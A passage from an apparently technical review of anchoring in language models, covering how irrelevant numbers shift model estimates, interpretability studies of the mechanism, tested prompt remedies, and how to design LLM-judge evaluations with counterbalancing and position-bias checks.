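| Gemma-2B | 26.8 | 24.3 | 11.6 to 35.7 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 11.9 | 21.4 | 13.2 to 29.2 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 10.5 | 7.4 | 4.3 to 10.6 |
| Phi-2 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 1.5 to 12.1 |
| GPT-2 | 4.9 | 10.6 | 3.6 to 13.4 |

Only Llama-2-7B shifted far more on the famous question than on the others. Falcon-RW-1B shifted less on it than on any altered version, the opposite of what we would expect if repetition explained the shifts.

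Even Llama-2-7B wasn't repeating the published result. People's median answers were 25 and 45 percent after the low and high anchors, while the model's expected answers were 0.1 and 63 percent. Its expected answer after the high anchor was within 6 points of the anchor on all eleven questions, including the famous one. The answers after the low anchor varied much more, from 0.1 to 78 percent. The 63-point shift is so large because the model gave almost all its probability to "0%" after the low anchor, and one question isn't enough to tell whether a memory of the experiment contributed to that.

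Bose's results for gpt-oss-120B also count against repetition, because the design separates recognising an experiment from showing its effect. When the prompt named the anchoring experiment, the typical index stayed at zero on general-knowledge questions and rose only from 0.95 to 1.01 on invented commodities.

If the model were repeating results it had read, we would expect the reverse, since it can't have read any about commodities that Bose made up. It might have learned more generally that people in such studies move toward the number, but then naming the study should have raised the index on the ordinary questions too. The design can detect this kind of behaviour, because naming the conformity experiment had a large effect, raising conformity to 83 percent on the textbook task of comparing lines and to 39 percent on a matching task with strings of symbols. The anchoring result comes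 from one model, but it is good evidence that anchoring doesn't require repetition.

### Does a number make itself more likely?

*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) supports the copying explanation, though it didn't test anchors. It describes contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to give a token a higher probability because the token has already appeared in the prompt. This happened in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models even with randomly chosen tokens. Tokens from false statements gained more probability than random ones, so meaning affects the size of the effect but isn't required for it.

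Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency for whole sentences in 26 models. It weakened as the models grew, much as the SynAnchors scores generally do. It depended on 2 to 4 percent of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. Turning those heads off reduced the effect without hurting performance. If the same heads carry anchors, turning them off should also reduce anchoring, and this could be tested directly.

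Entrainment explains exact repetition of a number more easily than a partial shift toward it. Suppose a model always says that a pelican weighs 8 kilograms, but after the slot machine stops on 114, it says 114 in a tenth of the trials. Its average answer rises to 18.6 kilograms, although it never gives an answer between 8 and 114. In anchoring as usually described, the model would instead say 9 or 12. The two patterns can produce the same average, so an experimenter has to look at the individual answers to tell them apart. Some models also split numbers into digits, and copying the first digit of 114 would make 12 and 150 more likely too, though they resemble 114 more in their digits than in size.

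Copying alone also predicts that repeating the number will strengthen its effect. But in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), an instruction to restate every number in the prompt slightly weakened anchoring, although the difference was not significant. Copying does fit Jhang's result for Qwen3-8B very well, because that model's answers nearly matched numbers that the prompt had described as random, and it would not make sense to treat a number described as random as a hint.

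### Confident models move less

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested the role of uncertainty in six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). They used a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a distilled model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. The distilled models had learned to imitate a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. All six models answered 50 factual questions by dividing their probability among nine possible answers, both with and without a sentence about a slot machine.

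Confidence here is the highest probability that a model gives to any of the nine answers when the slot-machine sentence is left out. A model that gives a probability of 0.6 to Gandhi having died at 72 has a confidence of 0.6, even though he died at 78. Owusu and Feldman measured the anchor's effect as the total variation distance between the model's probabilities with and without the sentence.

Across all six models, an increase of one standard deviation in confidence was associated with a drop of about 0.04 in this distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The error in the unanchored estimate made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for confidence. The slot machine's number therefore had about as little effect on confident wrong answers as on confident right ones. The main results were the same on a larger set of 99 questions.

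These figures are regression coefficients, not correlations. The study reports a correlation of 0.63 between the total variation distance and the size of the change in the expected answer, so the distance is a reasonable but imperfect measure of anchoring. Of the changes, 82.5 percent went toward the anchor.

Some of the link with confidence follows from arithmetic. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a number in the prompt doubles the odds of one of them. If that answer started at 50 percent, it rises to 67 percent. If it started at 5 percent, because the model was confident in the other answer, it rises only to 9.5 percent. The odds double in both cases, but the total variation distance is 0.17 in the first and 0.045 in the second. A confident model's probabilities may therefore shift less even if the model is no better at ignoring the number. Comparing log-odds instead of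 probabilities would help to separate this arithmetic effect from a difference in the ability to ignore the number.

The next table gives the results for each model. The middle column shows how much the distance changes when confidence is one standard deviation higher, and the last column shows how much greater the distance is after a high anchor than after a low one.

| Model | Effect of confidence | Extra effect of a high anchor |
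|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | −0.055 | 0.056 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | −0.053 | 0.035 (not significant) |
| Llama, distilled | −0.066 | 0.023 (not significant) |
| Qwen, base | −0.023 (not significant) | 0.046 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | −0.084 | 0.128 |
| Qwen, distilled | −0.017 | 0.025 |

Owusu and Feldman conclude that further training strengthens the link between confidence and resistance. The link was close to zero when they pooled the two base models, and significantly stronger in the tuned and distilled models. But the table supports this conclusion less clearly. In the Llama family, the link is about as strong before instruction tuning as after it. In the Qwen family, it is strongest in the tuned model and weakest in the distilled one, which descends from a model specialised in mathematics. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the pooled result for base models is weak because the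 two models' confidence scales don't match. Further training evidently can change the link, but the direction may depend on the model and the training.

High anchors had a stronger effect than low ones in all six models, and the difference was significant in four. The slot-machine sentence may account for part of this difference, because the comparison prompt left the whole sentence out. If the sentence raised estimates a little whatever number it contained, it would add to the effect of a high anchor and cancel part of the effect of a low one. In the tuned Qwen model, high anchors raised the expected answer on 86 percent of questions, but low anchors lowered it on only 50 percent, which is no better than chance.

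The later study by Owusu and colleagues kept the sentence in the comparison prompt and replaced only the number with X's. The tuned Qwen model still moved further after high anchors (20 percent of the range of options) than after low ones (14 percent). The tuned Llama model moved further after low anchors (6 percent) than after high ones (2 percent), so high anchors don't always have a larger effect.

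### Copying and changing a model's activations

Experiments on a model's answers can show that a number has an effect, but not how it changes the answer. To find out, researchers look at activations, the values that each layer of the model computes at each position in the text. With an open model, they can record the activations from one prompt and copy some of them into a run on another prompt. If this changes the answer, the copied activations contain information that affects it. Researchers can also alter an activation, for example by setting it to zero.

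Huang and colleagues used this method on ten SynAnchors questions for which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already shown anchoring. They first ran each prompt normally. They then disrupted the answer by adding random noise to the words of interest, including the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. Finally, they restored one word's original activations in one of the 32 layers at a time and measured how much closer this brought the model's probabilities to those of the normal run.

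Restoring the anchor had some effect, but only before the middle layers, and generally less than restoring the subject of the question. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it happens early in the computation. But the result may show when the model finished reading the number rather than where the number affected its judgment. Early layers hold information about a word at that word's own position, and attention heads then carry it toward the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. After that, restoring the word at its original position can't help much. Also, because the normal run contained the anchor, the method measures how much the model uses the number but can't distinguish copying it from treating it as a hint.

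Huang and colleagues also counted how often DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the anchor. It did so less often on questions that showed little anchoring. This would fit a model that uses the number as a hint on some questions but not others, though a model could also mention a number without using it.

### Which pathways carry the anchor?

Owusu and colleagues searched more systematically in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They treated each model as a network of pathways connecting attention heads and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position. They then ranked these components and pathways by their estimated contribution to the anchor's effect on the logit difference between the correct option and the anchor option.

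To test a ranking, they ran the prompt without a number, kept the activations in the top-ranked pathways, and replaced all the others with activations from the prompt with the number. If the chosen pathways carry the whole effect, the model should still behave as though it had seen no number. The score is:

Recovery = (value with chosen pathways kept − value with number) / (value without number − value with number)

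If the logit difference is 4 without a number, 1 with it and 3.7 when the researchers keep the chosen pathways, recovery is (3.7 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 0.9. Across selections of different sizes, the best ranking of pathways scored 0.92 to 0.97, while the comparable ranking of components scored 0.60 to 0.71. The anchor's influence is therefore easier to isolate in the connections between components than in a few "biased" components.

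Models mostly used the same pathways for low and high anchors. The top 5 percent of pathways for each overlapped by 66 to 71 percent, compared with about 5 percent for two random selections of that size. Pathways found with one anchor also worked almost as well for the other. The base and tuned versions of a model overlapped nearly as much, by 64 to 66 percent, but the pathways often did not serve the same function in both versions. For low anchors, recovery in the base Qwen model fell from 0.92 to 0.29 when the researchers used the top 5 percent from its tuned version. A remedy that blocks certain pathways might therefore stop working after further training.

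The pathways started mostly in the earlier layers of the Llama models, which agrees with the tracing by Huang and colleagues, but in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. So anchoring doesn't start in the early layers of every model.

The models answered with a letter, so making the token "49" more likely could not directly change their answers. Copying could affect them only if the models matched the number in the slot-machine sentence to the same number in the list of options. This may well have happened, since the list always included the anchor. Replacing 49 in the list with 47 and 51 would show whether the effect extends to nearby values or depends on an exact match.

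### Changing a choice between numbers

*When Every Choice Is Correct* examined a simpler task, in which Qwen3-4B had to pick any number from 1 to 30. With one wording of the prompt, the model gave 17 a probability of 60 percent and 15 a probability of 40 percent. The researchers found a single neuron, one value inside an MLP block, that could change the model's top choice from 17 to 15. Adding a fixed amount to it just before the answer lowered the probability of 17 to 49 percent and raised that of 15 to 51 percent.

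The model wrote 1 as the first digit with or without the change. The researchers had stopped altering the neuron by the time the model chose the second digit, so the effect must have persisted in the model's stored activations. By restoring the original activations in small groups, they traced about two thirds of the effect to two neighbouring layers. An earlier change to a neuron can therefore affect a later digit even when the text so far is the same.

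But the researchers chose this wording because it was the only one of 18 in which any of their changes switched the top answer. It was also the wording in which the probabilities of 17 and 15 were closest. In a new wording where 17 was far ahead, a slightly stronger push on the same neuron had an effect in the same direction, but the answer stayed 17. This is how uncertainty should work, since an influence that can decide between two close answers may be too weak to change the result when one is far ahead.

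Changing the neuron's value can change the model's choice, but its natural value explains little about that choice. When the range was 1 to 40, setting the neuron to zero raised the share of replies that were 17 from 2 to 77 percent across new wordings. Yet copying its natural value between prompts that contained different earlier numbers had almost no effect on the next choice. Copying everything the model had stored at the position of the earlier number brought the probabilities for the second digit 75 to 90 percent closer to those of the other prompt. The model therefore stores information about an earlier number and uses it in a later choice. However, the study didn't test anchoring, and it doesn't explain why the model preferred 17 or why other models prefer larger numbers.

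### Which explanations fit which tasks?

Researchers have traced in detail how models process anchors and choose numbers only in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, because tracing requires access to the activations and is expensive in large models. The differences between Llama and Qwen show that a mechanism found in one small model may not exist in another. The search for a single neuron that controls number choice also failed in the two larger models where researchers tried it, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. In much larger models, researchers can so far test these explanations only by examining the models' answers.

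Copying combined with uncertainty best explains why unrelated numbers affect small models' estimates. It fits the findings that Qwen3-8B nearly repeats random numbers and that the effect is weaker in confident models. Larger models such as gpt-oss-120B barely change their estimates on familiar questions when the prompt says the number is random, so there is little effect to explain.

When the prompt doesn't say where the number came from, it is at least as plausible that the model treats it as a hint. This could explain why gpt-oss-120B adopted the anchor for invented commodities, but copying would produce the same answers. The missing test is one with an invented commodity and a number declared random. The anchoring index should be near 1 if the model copies the number and near 0 if it uses numbers only as hints.

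Earlier scores shown to model judges also seem to act more like hints than numbers to copy. On the creative-writing task that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined closely, GPT-4.1 became stricter after any low earlier score, and the effect was about the same for 1.0 as for 3.9. If the model were copying, 1.0 should have lowered its scores more. On their summarization task, the model's score did rise with the earlier score, which is consistent with both explanations.

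Copying explains little about a choice between two identical kettles with different item codes. Both codes are in the prompt, so copying makes both more likely, and it has no direct effect if the model answers "first" or "second". Anchoring also broke down in the tuned Qwen model when it had only two options. A preference for item 907 would more likely come from reading the code as a hint or from a general bias toward larger numbers. Uncertainty should strengthen either influence, because nothing else distinguishes the kettles. If the bias affects only which number the model writes, it should appear when the model answers with the item code but not when it answers "first" or "second".

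## Do reasoning, warnings or different questions reduce the effect?

Some remedies reduce anchoring in particular models, but none has worked reliably across models and types of question. A good remedy should make a model ignore randomly generated numbers but still use figures from reliable sources. Most experiments have tested only one of these two requirements.

### Four prompts from 2024

Lou and Sun tried four changes to the prompt with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They told the models to reason step by step, state general principles before reasoning, ignore the hint, or review and correct their own reasoning (reflection). They tested them on 12 questions in which the hint was another person's prediction, such as Tom's 60°F or Sally's 76°F for the temperature in Ottawa. These hints had an especially strong effect. GPT-4's average anchoring index was much higher on these 12 questions than over the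 whole set, where it was about 0.45.

Dividing the gap between the average answers by the gap between the two predictions, and then averaging over the 12 questions, gives these indices:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the hint | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflection | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Both models came close to adopting the prediction under every prompt. Only the reflection prompt lowered the index, and it did so only for GPT-4, by less than 0.01.

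For most of these prompts, that isn't clearly a failure, because someone's forecast is evidence about the temperature and a model that reasons carefully may well decide to use it. The results therefore don't show whether reasoning would stop a model from following an irrelevant number, such as one from a slot machine.

### Telling a model to ignore the number

The instruction to ignore the hint is a clearer test, because a model that follows it should give the same answer whichever prediction is in the prompt. GPT-4o's average answers for Ottawa were 15.3 degrees apart without the instruction and 15.6 with it. The instruction widened this gap on 9 of the 12 questions. It clearly helped both models on only one question, where the predictions were 1,700 apart. There the gap between average answers fell from 1,141 to 703 for GPT-4 and from 575 to 268 for GPT-4o.

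The instruction's wording may be partly responsible. It described the hint as the answer of an "expert" before asking the model to ignore it, whereas the hints themselves gave only a first name. This may have made the number seem more authoritative. Lou and Sun also cite an earlier study by Nguyen, in which an instruction to ignore the previous conversation didn't consistently reduce anchoring on five financial questions.

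Jhang tried a different warning in a follow-up experiment with five models. Jhang told the models not to copy the percentages in a problem as their final answer, and to write out how they updated their estimate. The share of answers that matched one of those percentages fell from 19 to 13 percent in Qwen3-8B, but rose from 7 to 17 percent in Gemma 4 26B. Each figure is based on about 70 answers, so both changes could be due to chance. The percentages were also relevant to the problems, so the experiment tested copying rather than the effect of irrelevant anchors.

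Instructions to ignore something sometimes change a model's answers. In another experiment, Jhang gave models a situation and its outcome, then asked how likely they would have thought the outcome was if they had known only the situation. Telling Claude Sonnet 5.5 to set the outcome aside lowered its average answer by 3.9 points out of 100. But its answers were then lower than when it hadn't seen the outcome, so the instruction may have made it overcorrect. The same could happen with an anchor, and measuring only the size of the change would make this look like a success. Warnings to model judges have also had mixed results, removing the effect of a wrong label but not the drop in scores after a low earlier score.

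### Showing a low and a high anchor together

Lou and Sun had more success when they put both predictions in the same prompt. On 8 of the 12 questions, the predictions lay on either side of GPT-4's unanchored answer, and including both left its answer almost unchanged. For Ottawa, it estimated 68.5°F with both predictions and 68°F with neither. On the other four questions, its answers still moved far from the unanchored baseline, for example from 6 to 10 and from 16 to 22.

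We would expect this result if two opposite pulls cancelled out. The midpoint of the Ottawa predictions is 68°F, so a model that simply averaged them would also give the unanchored answer. GPT-4 may therefore have been just as susceptible to anchoring as before.

Choosing a second anchor that cancels the first also requires knowing roughly what the model would have answered without either. Showing the model two genuine forecasts is sensible even if they don't cancel out, because two opinions are usually better than one. But if the first number is random, adding a second random number could easily make the answer worse.

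### Asking for independent criteria first

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of remedies on two small models, using their SynAnchors questions. Three of the remedies only add text to the conversation:

- a request to "think cautiously" about the question;
- a background fact that doesn't give away the answer, such as the number of households in the UK for a question about the plastic packaging that UK homes throw away;
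- a further turn that asks the model to rethink its answer and give a more accurate one.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on unbiased conversations and, separately, used a method called DoLa, which chooses tokens by comparing the predictions of an early layer with those of the final layer. The last remedy, which they call Anti-DP, asks the model how it would judge the question without a reference value. The model writes up to 128 tokens about its own criteria and then answers again.

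The table shows the results for questions that begin with a comparison to a high or low anchor.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B: index | Llama-3.1-8B: questions anchored | Qwen2.5-7B: index | Qwen2.5-7B: questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 38.3% | 0.463 | 43.3% |
| Think cautiously | 0.368 | 38.3% | 0.470 | 46.7% |
| Background fact | 0.410 | 43.3% | 0.418 | 38.3% |
| Rethink the answer | 0.368 | 36.7% | 0.557 | 55.0% |
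| Fine-tuning | 0.394 | 38.3% | 0.464 | 43.3% |
| DoLa, low layers | 0.369 | 36.7% | 0.420 | 43.3% |
| DoLa, high layers | 0.377 | 38.3% | 0.393 | 40.0% |
| Own criteria first | 0.305 | 19.0% | 0.344 | 34.5% |

Asking for criteria worked best, halving the share of anchored questions in Llama and lowering it by about 9 points in Qwen. Asking for a rethink also adds a turn, but it did little for Llama and made anchoring worse in Qwen, so the extra turn doesn't explain the improvement. When a model rethinks, the conversation still contains the anchor and an answer that the anchor may already have shifted. The content of the model's reasoning seems to matter more than a second chance to reason. Similarly, asking people why an anchor might be wrong has worked better than warning them.

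The figures for fine-tuning probably understate its effect. Huang and colleagues kept the original results for the questions used in training and averaged them with new results for the other questions, which shrinks any change.

On questions that follow an unrelated sentence, the share of anchored answers rose when the prompt asked for criteria, from 29 to 33 percent in Llama and from 35 to 50 percent in Qwen. With the background fact, Llama's share rose to 62 percent. But these figures use relative error, which would count a useful fact's improvement to an answer as anchoring unless the unanchored answers came from prompts with the same remedy. The anchoring index avoids this problem because the conversations with high and low anchors both include the remedy.

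A lower index isn't necessarily an improvement either. The anchors in the comparison questions are all fairly close to the truth, so a small model that knows little about the subject may answer more accurately by staying near them. To tell whether a remedy helps, researchers would also have to report how far the answers are from the truth.

### Does more reasoning help?

In the main SynAnchors results, the two reasoning models had the lowest anchoring indices. Jhang reports that Takenami and colleagues also found less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations. But reasoning models often differ from other models in size and knowledge, so a better test is to change the amount of reasoning in one model.

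*The Long Road to the Same Answer* compares reasoning models with similar models that don't reason, using 30 of the management scenarios of Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. It also limits reasoning to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. It measures anchoring as the shift in the average answer divided by the length of the answer scale. The average shift was 0.163, or about 16 points toward the anchor on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. All seven models shifted toward the anchor, by 0.11 to 0.20 of the scale.

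The study found no significant decrease in anchoring as models reasoned more. Its conclusion that no level of reasoning moved anchoring at all is too strong, though, because the higher limits hardly made the models reason more:

| Model | Average tokens, limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
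| Qwen3 (thinking) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Claude and GPT-5.1 could also run with no reasoning, so for them the experiment mainly compares no reasoning with a few hundred tokens of it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 couldn't run without reasoning and often exceeded the lowest limit on it. The main results pool all six biases, and in most of the others the models leaned the opposite way from people. Only five scenarios tested anchoring, so the study could easily have missed a moderate reduction.

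These results don't really conflict with those of Huang and colleagues. The questions in SynAnchors are mostly factual, so a model that reasons may recall something that improves its estimate. A question about how much of a budget to allocate has no correct answer to recall. The anchor in such a question also looks like a hint, and more reasoning could just as easily give the model reasons to use it.

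The studies also tested different remedies. In the SynAnchors test, the prompt instructed two small models to ignore the reference value and set their own criteria. A higher token limit gives newer, larger models room to reason without directing what they consider. The measures aren't directly comparable either, because the anchoring index depends on how far the anchor is from the unanchored answer. A 16-point shift gives an index of 0.2 if that distance is 80 points and 0.8 if it is 20. Researchers could settle the question by testing one model on the same items with reasoning on and off, each with and without the request for criteria.

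In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested eight biases in 45 models. According to *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, two reasoning models in their test resisted framing effects better than other models, but showed no comparable improvement on the other biases. More detailed prompts reduced most biases by up to 14.9 percent and made one worse. The 14.9 percent is the largest reduction across several biases, so it's a poor guide to the effect on anchoring.

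A model's reasoning does not reliably show whether it has discounted an anchor. In earlier work by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models usually did not mention the hints that had influenced them.

### Restating every number

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* also tested an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering, which was meant to redirect the model's attention. Anchoring fell in all five anchoring scenarios and in five of the seven models, but increased in DeepSeek-V3. The average reduction was 1.5% of the scale (p = 0.057).

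With only five scenarios, even a perfectly consistent result is hard to distinguish from chance, because all five would change in the same direction 1 time in 16 if the instruction had no effect. The size of the change is more informative. The reduction is about a tenth of the original shift of 0.163, and the 95 percent confidence interval implied by the test runs from a reduction of 0.031 to an increase of 0.001. Even a reduction of 0.031 would leave about four fifths of the anchoring in place.

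The study contrasts this instruction with longer reasoning, which it reports did not change anchoring. But neither result is significant, and the study didn't test the difference between them. A useful control would be an instruction to restate something else in the prompt, such as the names of the people involved. If that reduced anchoring just as much, the reduction would not depend on restating the numbers.

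### Asking for several estimates

People sometimes become more accurate when they make several estimates and average them. Jhang tested whether asking a model for several estimates instead of one reduces anchoring. The model gives five estimates with weights that add up to 1, and a program calculates their weighted average. In one example, a model estimated a probability as 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925 percent, almost the same as the 2 percent it gave when asked for a single number.

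The anchoring test used the 50 questions described earlier, with anchors a factor of 1.5 above and below the truth. When the prompt described the numbers as random, asking for five estimates had opposite effects on two models:

| Model | Index, one estimate | Index, five estimates | High answer ÷ low answer, one estimate | High answer ÷ low answer, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.338 | 2.15 | 1.32 |
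| gpt-oss-120b | 0.039 | 0.197 | 1.03 | 1.17 |

The shift shrank in Qwen3-8B and grew in gpt-oss-120b. Both results are descriptive, since neither model had a planned test of this change. The planned test for Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no significant difference.

One possible explanation for gpt-oss-120b's result is that when the model already knows the answer, it still has to list other numbers, and it uses the random number from the prompt as one of them. Suppose the true value is 100 and the model puts 80 percent of the weight on it and 20 percent on the random number. Its average would be 110 after the high anchor of 150 and about 93 after the low anchor of 67, which gives an index of about 0.20. This is close to the measured 0.197, though other sets of estimates would give the same index.

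Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.946 to 0.338, which is an improvement only if the model still responds to useful numbers. The fall alone doesn't establish that the format made the model more selective, because the format may have weakened its response to every number. In that case, its index for figures from the reliable reference source would have fallen just as far.

Asking for several estimates can also make answers less accurate. Jhang later tested four models on probability problems with known answers. The average error was 5.1 percentage points for a single answer, 7.8 for several estimates without weights and 10.5 with weights. Working through the arithmetic first reduced the error to 0.8 points. Replacing the weighted average with a plain average of the same estimates made almost no difference, so the extra error came from asking for the weights rather than using them. On problems that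 combined the rates of two groups, several weighted estimates were more accurate than a single answer, but one model accounted for most of the improvement.

### Changing the answer scale

A model can't easily repeat "70 percent" from a prompt if it has to answer on a scale from 0 to 13. Jhang compared this scale with the usual 0 to 100 in a pilot with only four problems per condition, using problems that included an irrelevant high or low anchor. After conversion to percentages, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's answers with high and low anchors was 3.3 points on the usual scale and 0.9 on the 0 to 13 scale.

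A larger experiment with four other models suggests that such changes can be superficial, though it used relevant percentages instead of irrelevant anchors. On the scale from 0 to 100, 40 of 128 responses repeated a number from the prompt exactly. On the scale from 0 to 13, only 1 did, so counting exact repeats alone would make the change of scale look effective. But once Jhang converted the answers to percentages, those from the 0 to 13 scale were close to the numbers in the prompt about as often as those from the 0 to 100 scale, and their average error was 6.8 points higher.

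## How can an evaluation keep irrelevant numbers from deciding its result?

No prompt or answer format reliably stops models from using irrelevant numbers, so researchers have to design evaluations in which those numbers can't decide the result. An evaluation of which of two summaries is better should keep irrelevant numbers out of the prompt as far as possible. To measure how strongly numbers affect choices, researchers have to include them and vary them systematically.

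### Removing numbers

The simplest protection is to delete every number that the judgment doesn't need. The program that runs an evaluation can keep track of item codes, queue numbers and attempt counts without showing them to the model. A developer who wants an independent second opinion should also remove earlier scores and start a new conversation for each text, so that the model can't see its own previous ratings. Prices, star ratings and review counts should stay when the model is choosing a product, because a sensible buyer would use them and deleting them would change the question.

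The model still needs a way to name the option it chooses, and both letters and digits can bias its answer. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* addresses this by labelling each pair of jokes with two random letters, such as K and F, so no joke has the same label throughout. But the published procedure draws the letters once per pair and uses them in both orders. If each joke keeps its letter when the order changes, a bias towards K over F will favour the same joke both times. This should average out over the 1,225 pairs that 50 jokes can form, but it makes the result for any single pair less reliable. Swapping the letters between the two jokes in half the trials would fix this.

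*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) includes a simple check for label effects. A judge is given the same two answers twice, once labeled A and B and once labeled 1 and 2, and the researchers count how often it picks the same answer. Low agreement suggests that the labels influence the choice. However, a judge may also choose differently when the same prompt is repeated, so the check needs to compare this agreement rate with the rate for identical prompts.

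Testing a model only with identical prompts can make its choices look more stable than they are. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the model JEV picked the same winner 98.6 percent of the time when researchers repeated 493 requests exactly. When they reversed the order of the two options, almost 9 percent of its choices changed.

### Randomising and counterbalancing

Some numbers have to stay because the task requires them or the researcher wants to study them. A random-number generator should choose these numbers, since neither people nor models pick numbers evenly. The paper *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* reports that across four studies of people, 28.4 percent of 1,770 respondents chose 7 when they had to name a number from 0 to 9. For numbers up to 20, instruction-tuned models most often chose 14 in 12 of 33 test conditions and 13 in another 8. A model that invents item codes for an experiment would probably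 repeat a few numbers.

Randomising the numbers gives each option the higher one about half the time. Counterbalancing makes it exactly half, and does the same for position and label. Suppose a model compares a steel kettle with a glass one. The steel kettle can come first or second, have the higher or lower code, and be labelled "A" or "B". This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 layouts, and each needs the same number of trials. Two identical kettles need only four layouts, because swapping their descriptions changes nothing.

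A standard correction for position can't replace this, because the effect varies with the question, the language and the kind of option. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested model judges in several languages and found an average position score of +0.14, where a positive score means that the judges favoured the first response. The score was +0.20 when they judged relevance and +0.06 when they judged naturalness. It was also more than twice as high in English, Norwegian and Spanish as in Hindi, Yoruba and French. A correction based on English texts would therefore be too large for Hindi ones.

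Counterbalancing can also improve a judge more than repetition does with the same number of samples. *GYROval* describes a comparison by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-4 judged pairs of texts. Its verdicts agreed with human verdicts 60.9 percent of the time with six samples in one order, and 62.5 percent when the six samples were split between the two orders. For ChatGPT, agreement rose from 55.6 to 58.7 percent. These gains are small, but they required no extra samples.

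### Five conditions for two identical kettles

To measure the number effect itself, an experimenter can use five conditions:

| Condition | First kettle | Second kettle | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| High number first | Item 907 | Item 112 | Combines the higher number with the first position |
| High number second | Item 112 | Item 907 | Combines the higher number with the second position |
| Equal numbers | Item 112 or 907 | The same number | Measures the position effect when the codes don't differ |
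| No numbers | No code | No code | Shows whether having a code changes the choice |
| Stated to be random | 112 or 907 | The other number | Shows whether the model reads the code as a hint |

In the earlier example, the kettle with the higher code won 78 percent of trials when it came first and 58 percent when it came second. That gives a number effect of 18 points and a position effect of 10. The first two conditions together rule out position as the cause of the 18 points, but they don't show why the number matters.

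If position has the same effect when the codes are equal, the first kettle should win about 60 percent of those trials. If it wins 90 percent, the model relies on position much more when it can't choose by code. The 10-point effect then applies only to pairs with different codes, and the experimenter shouldn't use it to correct other results.

The condition without numbers tests whether the presence of codes alone changes the model's answers. If a model said "no preference" in 90 percent of trials without codes but in only 50 percent with equal codes, that would suggest that the codes make the two kettles look like separate products, even when they don't favour either one.

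In the last condition, the prompt adds that a random-number generator produced both codes, and the higher code again comes first in half the trials. If the number effect falls from 18 points to 2, the model was mostly using the code as a clue about the product. If the effect stays near 18, a general preference for larger numbers is more likely. The added sentence may draw attention to the codes, so some trials should replace it with a sentence of similar length that mentions the codes but not their origin, such as "Both item numbers are printed on the box."

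The experimenter needs many pairs of codes, each used in all the conditions, and preferably several products.

### What averaging doesn't fix

Averaging over the two orders stops position from favouring one option in the overall result, but it doesn't make individual answers reliable. A shopper who asks once sees only one order. In the example above, the higher-numbered kettle's chance of winning changes by 20 points depending on whether it is listed first or second.

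The average position bias can be small even when many answers depend on position. In one study in *JEV versus LLMs*, the average bias was only 0.003 on a probability scale, but 8.5 percent of choices changed with the order. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found something similar with GPT-4.1-mini. The model usually preferred the first response on 17 of 29 questions and the second (or a tie) on 12, a split that could easily be due to chance. But it had a significant position bias on 24 of the 29 questions when each was analysed separately. Some of these biases favoured the first response and others the second, so they largely cancelled out.

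Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give an exact formula for this. For two options shown in both orders, it reduces to:

Bias in the overall share = share of questions where the order changes the choice × bias among those questions

Suppose the order of two options changes a model's choice on 40 percent of questions, and on those questions it picks the first option 60 percent of the time. That is 10 points above an even split, so the first option wins 54 percent of all trials (50 + 0.4 × 10). A second model's choice changes on only 8 percent of questions, but it always picks the first option on those, so the first option again wins 54 percent of trials. The two models have the same average bias, but the first model's individual answers are far less reliable.

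Ok and colleagues also compared two remedies across 41 models and 12 tests. One corrected for each model's preference for certain letters, and the other combined the model's probabilities from showing the options in one order and in reverse. Both roughly halved how much accuracy depended on the right answer's letter, but only the second noticeably reduced how often reordering the options changed the model's answer, by about a third. Part of that reduction came from questions on which the model settled on the same wrong option, so consistency is worth reporting but doesn't show that an answer is right.

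### Several wordings

A single wording can create or hide a number effect, and some of the questions Blumer and colleagues used almost asked for the larger number. A person should therefore read every paraphrase before using it, especially if a model wrote it. Results should also be checked separately for each wording, because an effect that appears in only one of four wordings may be due more to that wording than to the number.

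Combining answers from several wordings and orders could make a model's preferences look circular even if the model were consistent within each. *Multiple latent orderings* therefore repeated its analysis of circular preferences separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and the excess inconsistency remained in all of them. An experimenter with enough data can check a number effect in the same way.

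### Letting the model say "no preference"

*BayesJudge* (2026) proves that forced choices can't show how often a model is indifferent. Suppose two models each pick the higher-numbered kettle in 68 percent of forced choices. If the prompt allowed "no preference," one model might never give that answer, while the other might give it 90 percent of the time and split its remaining answers 68 to 32.

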